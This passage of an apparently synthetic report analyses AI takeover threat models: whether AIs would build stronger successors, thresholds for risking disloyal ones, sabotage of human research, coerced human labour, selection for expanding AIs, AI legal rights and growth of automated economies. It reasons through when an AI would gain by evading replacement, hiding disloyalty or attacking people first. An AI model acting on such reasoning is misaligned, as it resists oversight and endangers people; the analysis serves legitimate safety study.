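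The chest experiment shows that misgeneralisation happens, but not how common it is in more capable systems. Salib gives three reasons to expect it often. Many goals correlate with reward in training, so an AI will probably learn one of them before it learns the intended goal. Concrete goals, such as finding food, are easier to plan around than abstract ones, such as having many descendants. Developers also discard AIs that visibly pursue the score itself. These reasons make some mismatch plausible, but a mismatch need not be a disaster for the maker. If the successor made a thousand times as many paper clips as the maker could, casting most and bending the rest, the maker might still get more bent paper clips than it could have made alone.

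### Six possible orders and a plateau

According to Salib, whether an AI would act on this danger depends on three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning the improved system. The table lists the six orders in which these could arise and Salib's ratings of the danger each poses to people. The ratings in the last column take into account what the world would have to be like for each order to be likely.

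| Order in which the abilities arise | What the AI does | Danger at first sight | Danger if this order were likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise risk, align | Improves, then pauses until it can align | Moderate | Moderate or high |
| Improve, align, recognise risk | Improves without a pause | High | Low |
| Recognise risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align | Low | Low |
| Recognise risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low | Low |
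| Align, recognise risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High | Low |
| Align, improve, recognise risk | Improves as soon as it can | High | Low |

Salib thinks an AI will most likely recognise the risk first, then become able to improve itself, and learn to align successors last. To recognise the risk, an AI needs to know that it has goals and that a stronger system might have others. Self-improvement requires the same awareness plus the skill to do advanced machine learning research. Alignment looks hardest because there seem to be far more ways to build a capable system than to build one that is also aligned. People's abilities fit this pattern. Most can understand the danger, a few can improve on the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment.

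Salib therefore expects progress to plateau for a time when AIs reach roughly human-level ability, "at least if AIs have their way", because they will understand the danger of improving themselves but be unable to remove it. Classic accounts of AI risk instead predict rapid acceleration at about that point. During the plateau, people would have a chance to solve alignment before AIs did.

The low ratings in the last column are open to doubt. Salib reasons that if AIs usually learned to align successors before they could improve themselves, alignment would have to be an easy problem, and people would probably solve it soon as well. But alignment could be easier for an AI than for people, because an AI that wants only bent metal has to preserve one simple preference, while people would want a successor to respect almost everything they value. Such an AI could be ready to improve itself safely,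 by its own standards, long before people had solved alignment.

The prediction also holds only if AIs act on the danger as well as understand it. In 2024, Salib noted that GPT-4 could readily explain the risk but did not yet seem very good at machine learning research. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes a small trial with a more recent AI. As an ordinary user, Conitzer asked it to train the largest language model it could from scratch. It trained one without further help, then improved it at Conitzer's request. The new model was far weaker than its maker and no threat to it, so the trial provides little evidence about whether an AI would build a stronger one. Conitzer also reports that AI companies are starting to pursue self-improvement. Progress that people order and pay for does not refute a prediction about what AIs would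 choose, but it makes a plateau less likely.

### Robots, copies and stronger systems

These arguments are about systems that might have goals of their own, so they give an AI no reason to distrust welding robots that it steers itself. If the AI had more robots than it could steer, it would have to give them more independence or leave part of the work to other AIs, and the arguments might then apply. But simple controllers could handle routine jobs like welding, so the AI might build a very large number of robots before this happened.

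An AI could also avoid most of the danger by improving its own hardware. Salib calls this a relatively limited and low-risk kind of self-improvement, because the AI could run many times faster without any new training. The AI might still change, however. Salib compares it to a very fast emulation of a human brain, which would find the outside world so slow that it might solve problems very differently from the original person. The AI would also have to do many complicated things in the physical world, perhaps including building a chip factory, which would give people a better chance to notice and stop it. Robot factories and mines have the same drawback, so the kinds of expansion that pose the least risk to an AI's goals are also the ones people are most likely to notice.

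Exact copies start with the same learned goals as the original, so one wouldn't prefer bending while the other preferred casting. But like the rival paper-clip makers, they could come into conflict if their goals referred to themselves. Suppose, using this report's own figures, that an AI makes 100 paper clips a day and could raise the total to 150 by creating a copy and sharing its steel equally. If the AI counts all paper clips, it gains 50. If it counts only those it makes itself, it loses 25, because it and the copy each make 75. It would gain if it could keep enough steel to make 110 and leave the copy enough for 40. But the copy has the same goal and abilities, so it has no reason to settle for the smaller share.

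Salib thinks that goals referring to the AI itself are the likely default, because training rewards an AI for what it does. An AI rewarded whenever anyone made a paper clip would learn very little. But rewarding an AI for its own actions does not determine what it comes to care about. An AI rewarded for cleaning rooms may come to want clean rooms, no matter who cleans them, in which case a copy would help. Even a goal that refers to "itself" may not put copies in conflict. Developers often train a model by running many instances at once and adjusting a single set of parameters based on how all of them did, so "itself" could mean the model rather than one instance, and a copy would again be a helper.

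Copies that share a goal can also behave badly as a group. Salib points out that corporations and governments often act in ways that do not match the goals of the people in them. An AI could reduce this risk by deleting each copy once it finished its task and by not letting copies make copies. The AI would also be about as strong as any copy that turned against it. It would not have this protection against a stronger successor, so building one is the kind of expansion it has most reason to avoid.

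### How much trust is enough

An AI that recognises this risk might still accept it. In the Digitopoly post, Gans writes that the paper-clip AI would have to be "100 percent certain" of keeping control before it improved itself. An AI that compared expected results, as in Carlsmith's framework, would often need much less certainty.

The following example is this report's own, with assumed values. An AI values its prospects without a successor at 0.3, on a scale where 1 means achieving its goal completely. It values its prospects with a loyal successor at 0.9, and with a disloyal one at 0. If p is the chance that the successor is loyal, the AI should build it when

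0.9 × p > 0.3

which means when p is above one third. Now suppose people will soon replace the AI anyway, so that its prospects without a successor are only 0.05. A chance of loyalty of about 6 per cent is then enough. The table also shows what happens if a disloyal successor would achieve a little of what the AI wants.

| AI's prospects without a successor | Chance of loyalty it needs if a disloyal successor is worth 0 | Chance it needs if a disloyal successor is worth 0.1 |
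|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 94% | 94% |
| 0.6 | 67% | 63% |
| 0.3 | 33% | 25% |
| 0.05 | 6% | Any chance is enough |

How people treat an AI affects how well it expects to do without a successor, and so how much risk it should accept in creating one. Salib observes that developers tend to stop running old models once they have better ones, and counts this as a reason for AIs to obstruct human research. It is also a reason for an AI to risk creating its own successor before its owners replace it.

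Salib's prediction of a pause would make sense if an AI could improve its odds by waiting. Suppose the AI in the example could build a successor now with a 50 per cent chance of loyalty, or study alignment for a year and raise the chance to 80 per cent. Building now is worth 0.45. Waiting is worth 0.05 if people decide to replace the AI during the year, and 0.72 if they don't. The AI should wait if the chance of that decision is below about 40 per cent. So an AI in this position could reasonably pause for a while, but it would not need to wait until it had solved alignment completely.

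The scale from 0 to 1 suits an AI with a limited goal, but an open-ended goal changes the result. If an AI values every paper clip equally, and a loyal successor would make a million times as many as the AI could make itself, a chance of loyalty just over one in a million would justify building the successor. The fear of disloyal successors is therefore least likely to restrain the paper-clip AI that both Gans and Salib use as their example. It would do more to restrain an AI that could get most of what it wanted without help.

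An AI might also have a better chance than people of creating a loyal successor. It could train many trial versions in isolation and compare their choices with its own, or start with small changes and use each improvement to check the next one more carefully. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on superhuman AI, suggests that an AI produced by current training methods might find a way to build a much more comprehensible one. It predicts that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, since being smarter helps with almost any goal.

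Salib would answer that an AI of roughly human ability has no obvious way to solve alignment, which human researchers have not solved. Conitzer raises a related difficulty with proposals to hand alignment research over to AIs. Whoever builds the system that will do all later alignment work must align that system first. This applies to AI and human developers alike. Nobody has measured how well AIs can align systems stronger than themselves, so the chance that a successor will be loyal, which these calculations depend on, remains a guess.

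### When someone else would build anyway

If a rival may also build a stronger system, an AI can't remove the danger by refusing to build one. Conitzer models this as a game in which two players each decide whether to start a process of repeated self-improvement. A player that starts one gains 1, and each process does expected damage r to both players. Conitzer has companies or countries in mind, but the players could also be two AIs considering whether to create successors.

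The result depends on r and on whether two processes are more dangerous than one. Conitzer works through the cases r = 1/4, 3/4 and 3/2, and the payoffs give the full ranges:

| Damage r | If two processes do twice the damage of one | If two processes do no more damage than one |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Both build, and both gain | Both build, and both gain |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | Both build, though both would be better off if neither did | Both build, and both gain |
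| Above 1 | Neither builds | Either both build or neither does |

When two processes do twice the damage and r is between 1/2 and 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had built. When a second process adds no damage and r is above 1, each player should build only if it expects the other to. Conitzer compares this to two tenants in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if the other did not, but once one does, the other might as well enjoy some too. Conitzer finds it strange that anyone would end up in that situation, but suggests that players used to racing each other with less dangerous technology may go on expecting a race out of habit.

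The distinction matters for Salib's claim that AIs could jointly resist self-improvement. In the flammable house, each AI needs only some assurance that the other will hold back. In the prisoner's dilemma, each would still gain by breaking an agreement, so they would need a way to enforce it. Salib suggests that AIs could cooperate more easily than people because they might reveal their code to each other, and exact copies could partly predict each other's plans. Very few AIs may also be able to improve themselves at first, and a single one would have no others to coordinate with.

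Revealing code may not help much, however. Salib acknowledges that the other AI would have to understand the code, which could be hard. This problem is closely related to the one that makes successors risky. If an AI cannot find its own goal among billions of parameters, it will probably struggle to find another AI's intentions there. Copies avoid some of this difficulty, but AIs from competing developers would not be copies.

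Even if AIs agreed among themselves, people might continue to build stronger systems for their own reasons. Salib suggests that AIs might then sabotage human research by corrupting data, adding bugs to code or damaging hardware, and that this could keep people from creating a superintelligence that destroys them. But AIs capable of doing this in secret would already be hard to control, and they could also sabotage projects that weren't dangerous.

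### The formal problem of trusting a stronger reasoner

An AI could not predict everything that a successor with better reasoning would do, because it would then already reason as well as the successor. To have good grounds for trusting the successor, it would need a reason to trust its decisions in general, much as a chess player can expect a grandmaster to win without knowing which moves the grandmaster will make. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied this problem in 2015 under the name *Vingean reflection*, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes it as the question of how agents might justify trusting successors that they cannot fully simulate.

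In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined the problem for AIs that act only on proof. They called such systems *tiling agents* if each could approve a successor built on the same pattern, like repeating tiles. *Seeking Collaborators*, a project description on the AI Alignment Forum, says more generally that a set of properties tiles if agents with those properties will not change them when they modify themselves.

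Suppose an AI opens a mine only if it can prove from certain axioms that the mine is safe. It wants to build a cleverer AI that uses the same axioms and follows the same rule. The maker can prove that its successor will open a mine only after proving it safe. To conclude that the mine really will be safe, the maker must also prove this principle:

if my axioms prove that the mine is safe, then the mine is safe

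Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a system of this kind can prove the principle for a particular mine only if it can also prove directly that the mine is safe. The maker therefore cannot prove the principle for all mines at once, including those whose safety it has not established. It would have to check each mine itself, which defeats the purpose of building a smarter successor.

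The reason is easiest to see with a false statement such as 0 = 1. If a system could prove "if these axioms prove that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" about its own axioms, it could also prove that they never lead to 0 = 1. It would then have proved its own consistency, which Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can do. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that an AI considering whether to rewrite its own code has the same difficulty, since it cannot even affirm that its reasoning was sound before the change.

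A maker can get around the obstacle by using stronger axioms than its successor, because a stronger system can often prove that a weaker one is sound. But each generation would then have weaker axioms than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to construct an endless line of agents in which each can justify switching on the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead changes the logic of knowledge and belief so that the obstacle does not arise.

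Modern AIs do not act only on proofs, so Löb's theorem does not explain why one of them would refuse to build a successor. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) similarly argued that AI's recent successes had come from statistical learning, and that proofs about the outside world are no more reliable than the probabilities an agent assumes at the start. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) notes that the obstacle from Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility. Such an agent can act on a one-third chance that its successor will be loyal, but it still needs a way to estimate that chance. According to the 2026 survey, how work on trusting successors applies to systems based on language models is an open question.

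Testing successors has limits too. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic test that always reaches a verdict can accept every real improvement and nothing else. The proof constructs a candidate that runs the test on itself, then performs badly if the test accepts it and well if the test rejects it, so the verdict is wrong either way. The result also holds for tests that use some randomness. An AI could still avoid every bad successor by using a strict test that also rejects some good ones, so the theorem gives it a reason to improve more slowly rather than to stop.

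In practice, an AI would have a limited number of candidates and limited time to test each. Moser and colleagues show that under these limits it could reliably pick one that scored better within the test time, if there was one. But the score might not match what the AI wanted. They construct a series of successors in which each scores higher than the last but actually performs worse. For example, an AI that judged successors by how much its robots produced in a month might approve one after another that raised output by wearing out the machines faster.

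## Strategic analysis of rivals, detection and dependence on people

An AI that avoided creating dangerous successors would still have to deal with people. They own the land and factories it would need, and they can switch it off. For now, they also operate the power stations, mine the ore and repair the machines that make chips. If people stopped doing this work, today's AIs would lose power and could not replace their hardware as it wore out.

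### When AI could do without people

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (January 2026) estimates that self-sufficient AI, which could survive and grow without people, will possibly arrive within five years, and more likely than not within ten. Such systems would have to continuously repair their power supply and buildings, and find substitutes for whatever ran short. If everyone died while people still ran the power grid by hand, even AIs clever enough to do this work might not have enough robots to take over in time. Cotra expects the gap between having the ability and having the robots to be short, because AI companies and their suppliers would race to automate. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years once the AIs were capable enough.

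In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks AI will need people for much longer than Cotra does. His median estimate is 50 years. He sees less than a 10 per cent chance that AI will stop needing people within 20 years, and a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never will. He bases this partly on his reporting. Six years before the debate, he saw small delivery robots that worked well on a university's sidewalks and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since, but the robots are still not everywhere. Even after someone builds a robot with all the physical abilities of a person, Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or more that are cheap and easy to repair.

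Cotra and Lee disagree partly about why humanoid robots are so limited today. Cotra thinks the main problem is their brains, so better AI could quickly make existing bodies more useful. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, especially the hands, and break down too often. He also doubts that AIs would have all the knowledge they needed. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on this work because automating it is profitable, and that more intelligent AIs could learn the rest by trial and error. She also thinks AIs might invent a different technology altogether, such as tiny self-replicating machines. Lee considers that possible but thinks it could take decades.

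Lee's examples show how slowly robots spread when people do the engineering and profits are modest. They are weaker evidence about how fast robots would spread if AIs did much of the engineering. But Cotra's date depends on AI becoming much more intelligent while physical automation also advances, so a long delay in either would make the date too early.

Self-sufficiency would also arrive in stages. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra notes that removing people from any major industry today would stop its output entirely. An industry would reach what she calls "adequacy" when machines could produce anything at all without people, "parity" when losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would increase output. If the industries that make and run AI reached supremacy, Cotra expects that every country would depend on an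 automated military and that AIs could easily take over if they wanted to.

### People as a workforce

The essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* also makes Cotra's point that AIs would destroy themselves if they killed everyone before they were self-sufficient. It adds that if an AI killed only some people, the survivors could attack its data centres. It therefore describes a scenario in which an AI first gains power in one country and spends about a year building robots there, when it would be most vulnerable to attack from abroad, before it attacks anyone else.

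A hostile AI might not need to be completely self-sufficient before it attacked. It could do without a chip factory if its existing chips would last until it had built one, and it could use the fuel and materials that people left behind. But it would need enough robots to keep the power on from the first day, and it would not survive if its chips or supplies ran out before it could replace them. It might take that risk if it expected people to shut it down soon anyway.

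An AI that wanted power, and did not care whether people survived, might not need robots. People already know how to do the work, and they feed themselves, recover from injuries and train their own replacements. An AI could pay, persuade or threaten them. Cotra thinks AIs could take over the world and keep control of it while still relying on people for key physical tasks. She and Lee discuss a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever physical work an AI tells them to. Lee thinks this could be feasible a decade or more before robots can replace people, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. People could also come to work under an AI's direction through ordinary employment. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* describes AI-directed human labour as the first phase of very rapid industrial growth, before there are machines that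 can reproduce without people.

The more workers an AI needed, the more easily they could resist it. Cotra guesses that today's AIs depend on tens of millions of people. She suggests that a large AI population might eventually need only thousands, working alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks it would need far more, because the jobs that robots can't do are spread around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1 per cent of the work, that person has to be in Chile. Tens of millions of workers would have many chances to refuse. Cotra points out that if the number fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced or willing helpers could be enough for a takeover. An AI that still needed those helpers would defeat its own aims by killing everyone, but needing them would do little to stop it from taking control.

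Hiring people would also reduce an AI's need to build robots first. The AI with a thousand robots and ten years of work could finish sooner if it also hired a thousand people, without spending a year doubling its robots. But the number of people cannot double in a year, so an AI that kept growing would eventually run out of people to hire. After that, it could grow quickly only by building more machines.

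### Growth against exposure

Mines, factories and power lines are hard to hide, so an AI that built them without permission would probably meet resistance. It would be easiest to stop at the beginning, when it had few machines and little ability to defend them. In the deadline example, the risk of being stopped was the same in every month of expansion. If the risk is instead highest at the start, the AI would face the greatest risk before it had gained much.

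Suppose an AI controls a thousand robots and needs ten doublings to reach about a million. If people have a 20 per cent chance of stopping it during each doubling, it has about an 11 per cent chance of completing all ten. If it becomes too strong to stop after five doublings, its chance rises to about 33 per cent. If its owner approves of the expansion and the risk of being stopped is only 1 per cent per doubling, its chance is about 90 per cent.

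An owner could also pay for the factories, obtain permits and connect them to the grid. An AI acting alone would need land, materials and probably workers, and anyone who supplied them might object. So an AI that wanted more robots would usually do better to persuade its owner to build them. But the owner would then decide what the robots made and could take them away. If the AI expected never to control the robots, building more would serve its goals only where those goals overlapped with the owner's. If it expected to gain control later, it would have good reason to help the owner expand and to cause no trouble in the meantime. A loyal AI and a disloyal one might therefore recommend the same new factory, so the owner could not tell from the recommendation whether the AI was loyal.

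People might also respond to the power they expected an AI to gain. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites the historian Thucydides, who blamed a war between Athens and Sparta on the growth of Athenian power and the alarm it caused. An AI whose robots doubled in number every year would give people a similar reason to act early, because stopping two thousand robots would be easier than stopping sixteen thousand three years later. Slower growth would cause less alarm but leave the AI weak for longer.

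### Competition among states and firms

Owners and governments could decide not to allow rapid expansion, but Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that competition with rivals would keep such restraint from lasting. If one American state banned the robots, companies would build them in another. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from building or importing the robots, and the temptation to break the agreement would remain. Binder accepts that regulation would slow expansion but thinks some country would eventually allow it.

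Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. At that rate, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as an otherwise equal rival, because its output would have doubled twice before the rival began. It would keep this fourfold advantage as long as both grew at the same rate. If output doubled every two years instead, the leader would produce only twice as much as its rival, and if it doubled every six years, only about 26 per cent more.

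Countries that allowed expansion would also compete over how much of their output to reinvest. Binder calculates that an economy that reinvested half would double every 20 months instead of every 12. If two economies started at the same size and grew at these rates, the faster one would be four times as large after five years, having doubled five times instead of three. A government that used half its output to improve people's lives would therefore be as far behind by then as one that grew at the faster rate but started two years late.

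Davidson and MacAskill suggest that a country with twice a rival's GDP could have a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. They also discuss whether authoritarian governments might have an advantage in industrial growth, in which case a country could lose the race to build advanced AI but still win the race to build robots. But a larger economy does not guarantee that a country can impose its will, especially on a rival with nuclear weapons.

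The case for restraint is stronger if countries act together and control something that robots need. Binder argues that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere. That may be true of mines and ordinary factories, but it is much less true of advanced chips. In the *Asterisk* debate, Cotra calls the Taiwanese company TSMC the bottleneck in making AI chips, and Lee suggests that its workers' expertise may be hard to transfer. An agreement to limit the chip supply would therefore need relatively few governments and firms to cooperate, at least until others learned to make the chips.

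Inspectors could find a large new factory more easily than new software, so an agreement about robots should be easier to verify than one about AI research. Salib and Goldstein point to nuclear agreements in which countries repeatedly share and check information. Countries might also have time to respond to a violation. Binder expects that, even with suitable AI, an economy like today's would need several years to double its overall production, because it would start with few robots and too few of the machine tools needed to make more.

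Binder's argument works best if robots make a country richer and stronger, and governments mainly fear that a rival will get them first. If a government thought its own robots would probably escape its control, it would have reason to hold back even if its rivals did not. In Conitzer's game, this is the case in which each process adds more damage than its builder gains. An agreement against AIs that expand without human control therefore seems easier to reach than a ban on robot factories, which governments would want for themselves. Even a temporary agreement could help if people used the time to learn how to keep such AIs under control.

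### Selection for systems that expand

Expansion could become common even if most AIs had no reason to expand. Suppose one AI system in a hundred uses its robots to build more robots and AIs like itself, and the number of these systems doubles every year, while the other 99 never reproduce. After seven years there are 128 expanding systems, already a majority, and after ten years they make up more than 90 per cent of the total. This argument requires only that a few AIs pursue resources, so Gallow's objection that resources are often not worth pursuing does not affect it.

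*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) develops the idea using three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. AIs could meet all three, because companies would adapt them to different jobs, base new versions on old ones, and copy the most successful. Hendrycks compares this to web browsers, which improved as users switched to better ones and developers imitated them.

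Hendrycks also argues that selection would favour selfish AIs, meaning those that help their own kind spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. For example, a careful company might tell its AI never to break the law, while a less careful one tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI would have more options and might earn more, so other companies would copy it. Hendrycks expects competition to push people to give such AIs more and more control, but acknowledges that unprecedented global coordination could prevent this.

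*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) examines whether a market could keep such machines in check. In its model, each firm owns one machine, and software determines how the machine divides its output between new machines and goods for people. Each new machine inherits the software of the machine that made it. The supply of electricity is fixed, so the economy cannot grow without limit. In the efficient outcome, each machine makes one replacement for itself and uses the rest of its output to make goods.

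Suppose each machine makes three units of output, normally one new machine and two units of goods, but a small error causes some to make 1.1 new machines and 1.9 units of goods. If one machine in a hundred has the error and nobody intervenes, there will be as many faulty machines as normal ones after about 48 rounds. If buyers can read the software perfectly, they pay less for machines that divert output from goods, so firms use those machines less and they gradually disappear.

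The result changes if buyers can judge the software only by imperfect signs of how the machine performs. They can still easily notice a large error, but they may miss a small one. As the error shrinks, the market's power to contain the faulty machines falls much faster than those machines' advantage in reproduction. For example, if that power falls with the square of the error, halving the error halves the advantage but cuts the power to a quarter. A small enough error can therefore always spread, and once it has, a slightly larger bias towards making machines can spread in the same way. Ely and Szentes prove that, however accurate the signs are, the only stable outcome is one in which machines make only machines and people get no goods.

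The result shows where the process ends, not how long it takes. In the model, prices are the only defence, and nobody recalls faulty machines or notices that there are fewer goods every year. Real manufacturers could also install an approved copy of the software in every new machine, so that errors would not pass from one generation to the next. The model is more worrying for AIs that design or train their successors, since there might then be no approved copy to return to.

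The philosophers Boudry and Friederich challenge Hendrycks's argument more directly in *The Selfish Machine?*. Boudry does not dispute that natural selection can produce selfish machines. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he calls it a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures and a better basis for worry than instrumental convergence. But he doubts that AI development works like evolution in the wild. In *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, he compares it to domestication, arguing that people bred dogs to be friendly and obedient and could similarly select helpful, unaggressive AIs, even in a highly competitive race.

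The comparison with domestication works as long as people decide which AIs get copied and can tell which ones are helpful. Hendrycks points out that an AI can also spread by only appearing useful, which the people choosing might not detect. Domestication would not necessarily keep the number of AIs down. People breed more of the animals they find useful, so the most obedient robots might multiply fastest. They would then spread without being selfish, and the main dangers would come from the people who controlled them.

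### Trade instead of conflict

An AI that could buy what it needed would have less reason to take it. Salib and Goldstein start with a game between people and AIs whose goals differ. Each side can attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently, or leave the other alone. Switching off an AI or retraining it to change its goals counts as an attack by people. The numbers are only illustrative:

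| | AIs attack | AIs leave people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AIs 0 |
| People leave AIs alone | People 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and end up with 1,000 each instead of 3,000. Salib and Goldstein think current law would create this situation, because an AI's owner may delete it at any time and would often want to replace it with one that served the owner better. Threatening to punish the AI would add little, since it would already expect to be switched off. A contract not to attack would not help either, because if one side destroyed the other, nobody would be left to enforce it.

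Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI could, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 exchanges each has gained more than the 5,000 it could get from a successful attack. They leave out discounting, which they say would generally just mean more exchanges were needed.

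That understates the problem, because trade could end for good after any exchange. If the chance of this is h each time, the expected total is 3/h, however long the two sides hope to continue. This is more than 5,000 only if h is below 0.06 per cent, which is about a 20 per cent chance each year with one exchange a day. An AI that thought people were more likely than that to end the trade would do better to attack first. It could accept more risk if each exchange were worth more, so the result depends on how much people can offer compared with what an AI could seize.

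Even if trade is worth more, each side should still attack if it expects the other to, as in Conitzer's example of the flammable house. Salib and Goldstein argue that giving AIs legal rights would help by showing them that people intended to cooperate. They also cite evidence that trade encourages peace among people, though none of it involves a trading partner that could copy itself. In one randomised trial they cite, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace.

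People could have something to offer even if AIs were better at every job. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible and never has enough chips. It could use robots to maintain its computers, but the chips running the robots could not be used to find primes. It might do better to pay people, who do not need chips to work. But if energy were the scarce resource, the AI would want the energy that people use to stay alive, and trade would offer people little protection. Binder compares people to horses, which became surplus once engines could do their work.

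An AI with property could also pay companies to build its robots, which would make unauthorised expansion less attractive. But it could use that wealth to become strong enough not to need people. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest that AIs should lose their rights if they use their resources to increase their ability to harm people. They would also deny AIs any right to copy or improve themselves, because a rapid increase in numbers or ability could remove the incentives for peace. An AI that wanted unlimited growth would gain less from trade under these limits than one that needed only a fixed amount of computing time.

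Another of their examples helps show why the limits matter. If a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest, each could expect 40 per cent from fighting. Both would therefore prefer a peaceful split that gave each more than that. But if the AI expands until it has a 90 per cent chance of winning, it can expect 72 per cent from a war, so it has no reason to accept a peace that leaves people with more than 28 per cent. People who foresaw this would do better to fight while the chances were still even, unless they could trust the AI not to expand that far.

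## Economic calculations of how fast an automated economy could double

How much a country or an AI gains by expanding first depends on how fast its robots multiply. Physical output now takes decades to double. Nobody has run a fully automated economy, so Binder's claim that one could double its output in about a year comes from calculations with prices and production statistics.

### Why workers limit growth today

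Suppose a workshop has a hundred machines and a hundred people to run them. Its owner could buy a hundred more machines, but they would stand idle unless more people came to work there. In a whole economy the effect is less abrupt, because people can often get some use out of extra equipment. Economists commonly describe this with a formula such as

output = K^0.4 × L^0.6

where K is the stock of machines and buildings and L is the number of workers. Doubling K alone raises output by about 32 per cent. Doubling K and L together doubles it.

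Factories can make more machines but not more workers. Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, argues that this is why Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and why most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment instead of adding to it. If robots and AI systems could do all the work, factories could make labour as well as capital, and growth could continue without new inventions. Economists usually expect rich countries to need new ideas to keep growing, but they are assuming that factories can't make workers.

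Such growth depends on AI that can do the work. Binder expects that any AI able to do every remote job could also control robots, and notes that people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. Those arms show that a machine with fairly crude hands can do skilled work, but not that it can do so cheaply or quickly, since remote control was worthwhile only where people could not go themselves. So Lee's doubts about the hands and durability of today's robots still matter for when such growth could begin.

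### Why a robot pays for itself before an industry can double

A robot's payback time is how long it takes to earn back its cost. In Binder's example, a robot replaces labour at $30 an hour and works around the clock, so it does about $263,000 worth of work a year. If it costs $30,000 to make, it pays for itself in about six weeks. Both the price and the performance are optimistic. A $100,000 robot that was half as productive as a person, which is the most UBTech claims for its latest models, would take about nine months.

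A small company might briefly grow at Binder's pace. If it could buy unlimited $30,000 robots, rent them out at $30 an hour and spend all the income on more, its fleet would double about every four weeks. A whole industry could not do this, because the company relies on others for the factories that make the robots and the equipment the robots work with. If each robot needs $300,000 worth of tools, buildings and power supply, the robot and its equipment would take 15 months to earn back their cost, or longer if plentiful robots pushed down the price of labour.

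An AI that starts with a thousand robots can trade for parts while it is small compared with the surrounding economy, provided people will trade with it. This lets it grow faster than any self-contained industry could. Once it is large or on its own, the slowest part of its supply chain limits its growth.

Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) calculates a payback time for each sector of the US economy: how long its equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself, counting everything its suppliers use as well. No economy can sustain a growth rate higher than one divided by the longest of these times. With current methods, the payback time is about 18 days for steelmaking, about a month for machine tool making, and about 19 months for electricity from large solar farms. An economy that ran on those solar farms therefore could not double in less than 13 months, however cheap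 its robots were.

### Input-output tables and the von Neumann growth rate

To calculate how fast a whole economy could reproduce its equipment, Binder uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Aircraft manufacturers buy aluminium, for example, and aluminium producers buy ore and electricity. Companion tables list the machines and buildings each industry uses. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, he used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was off by only a couple of percentage points. That is a good result, but the 1950 economy still ran on human labour, and a fully automated economy would be much less like any in the data.

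The *von Neumann growth rate* is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. The mathematician John von Neumann published the underlying model in 1937, and QuantEcon's online lecture *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* shows how to compute the rate. An imaginary economy that makes only robots and small power stations illustrates the idea. The table shows how many robots and power stations it must use for a year to make one more of each.

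| Product | Robots needed | Power stations needed |
|---|---|---|
| One robot | 1 | 1 |
| One power station | 4 | 1 |

With 600 robots and 300 power stations, this economy can make 200 robots and 100 power stations in a year. Making the robots occupies 200 robots and 200 power stations, and making the power stations occupies the rest. At the end of the year it has 800 robots and 400 power stations. Both stocks have grown by a third, so their proportion is unchanged and they can grow by a third again the next year. At this rate, the economy doubles in about 2.4 years. No other mix allows faster growth for long. For example, making more robots in the first year would leave the economy short of power in the second.

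If a tenth of everything wore out each year, growth would fall from 33 to 23 per cent. If nothing wore out and a better method cut the number of robots needed to build a power station from four to two, the economy would grow by 41 per cent a year and double every two years.

Growth also depends on the starting mix of robots and power stations. An economy with 600 robots and only 150 power stations needs all of them for a year to build another 150 power stations. It ends the year with no more robots than before, and can start growing by a third a year only after that.

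### Binder's estimates for the United States

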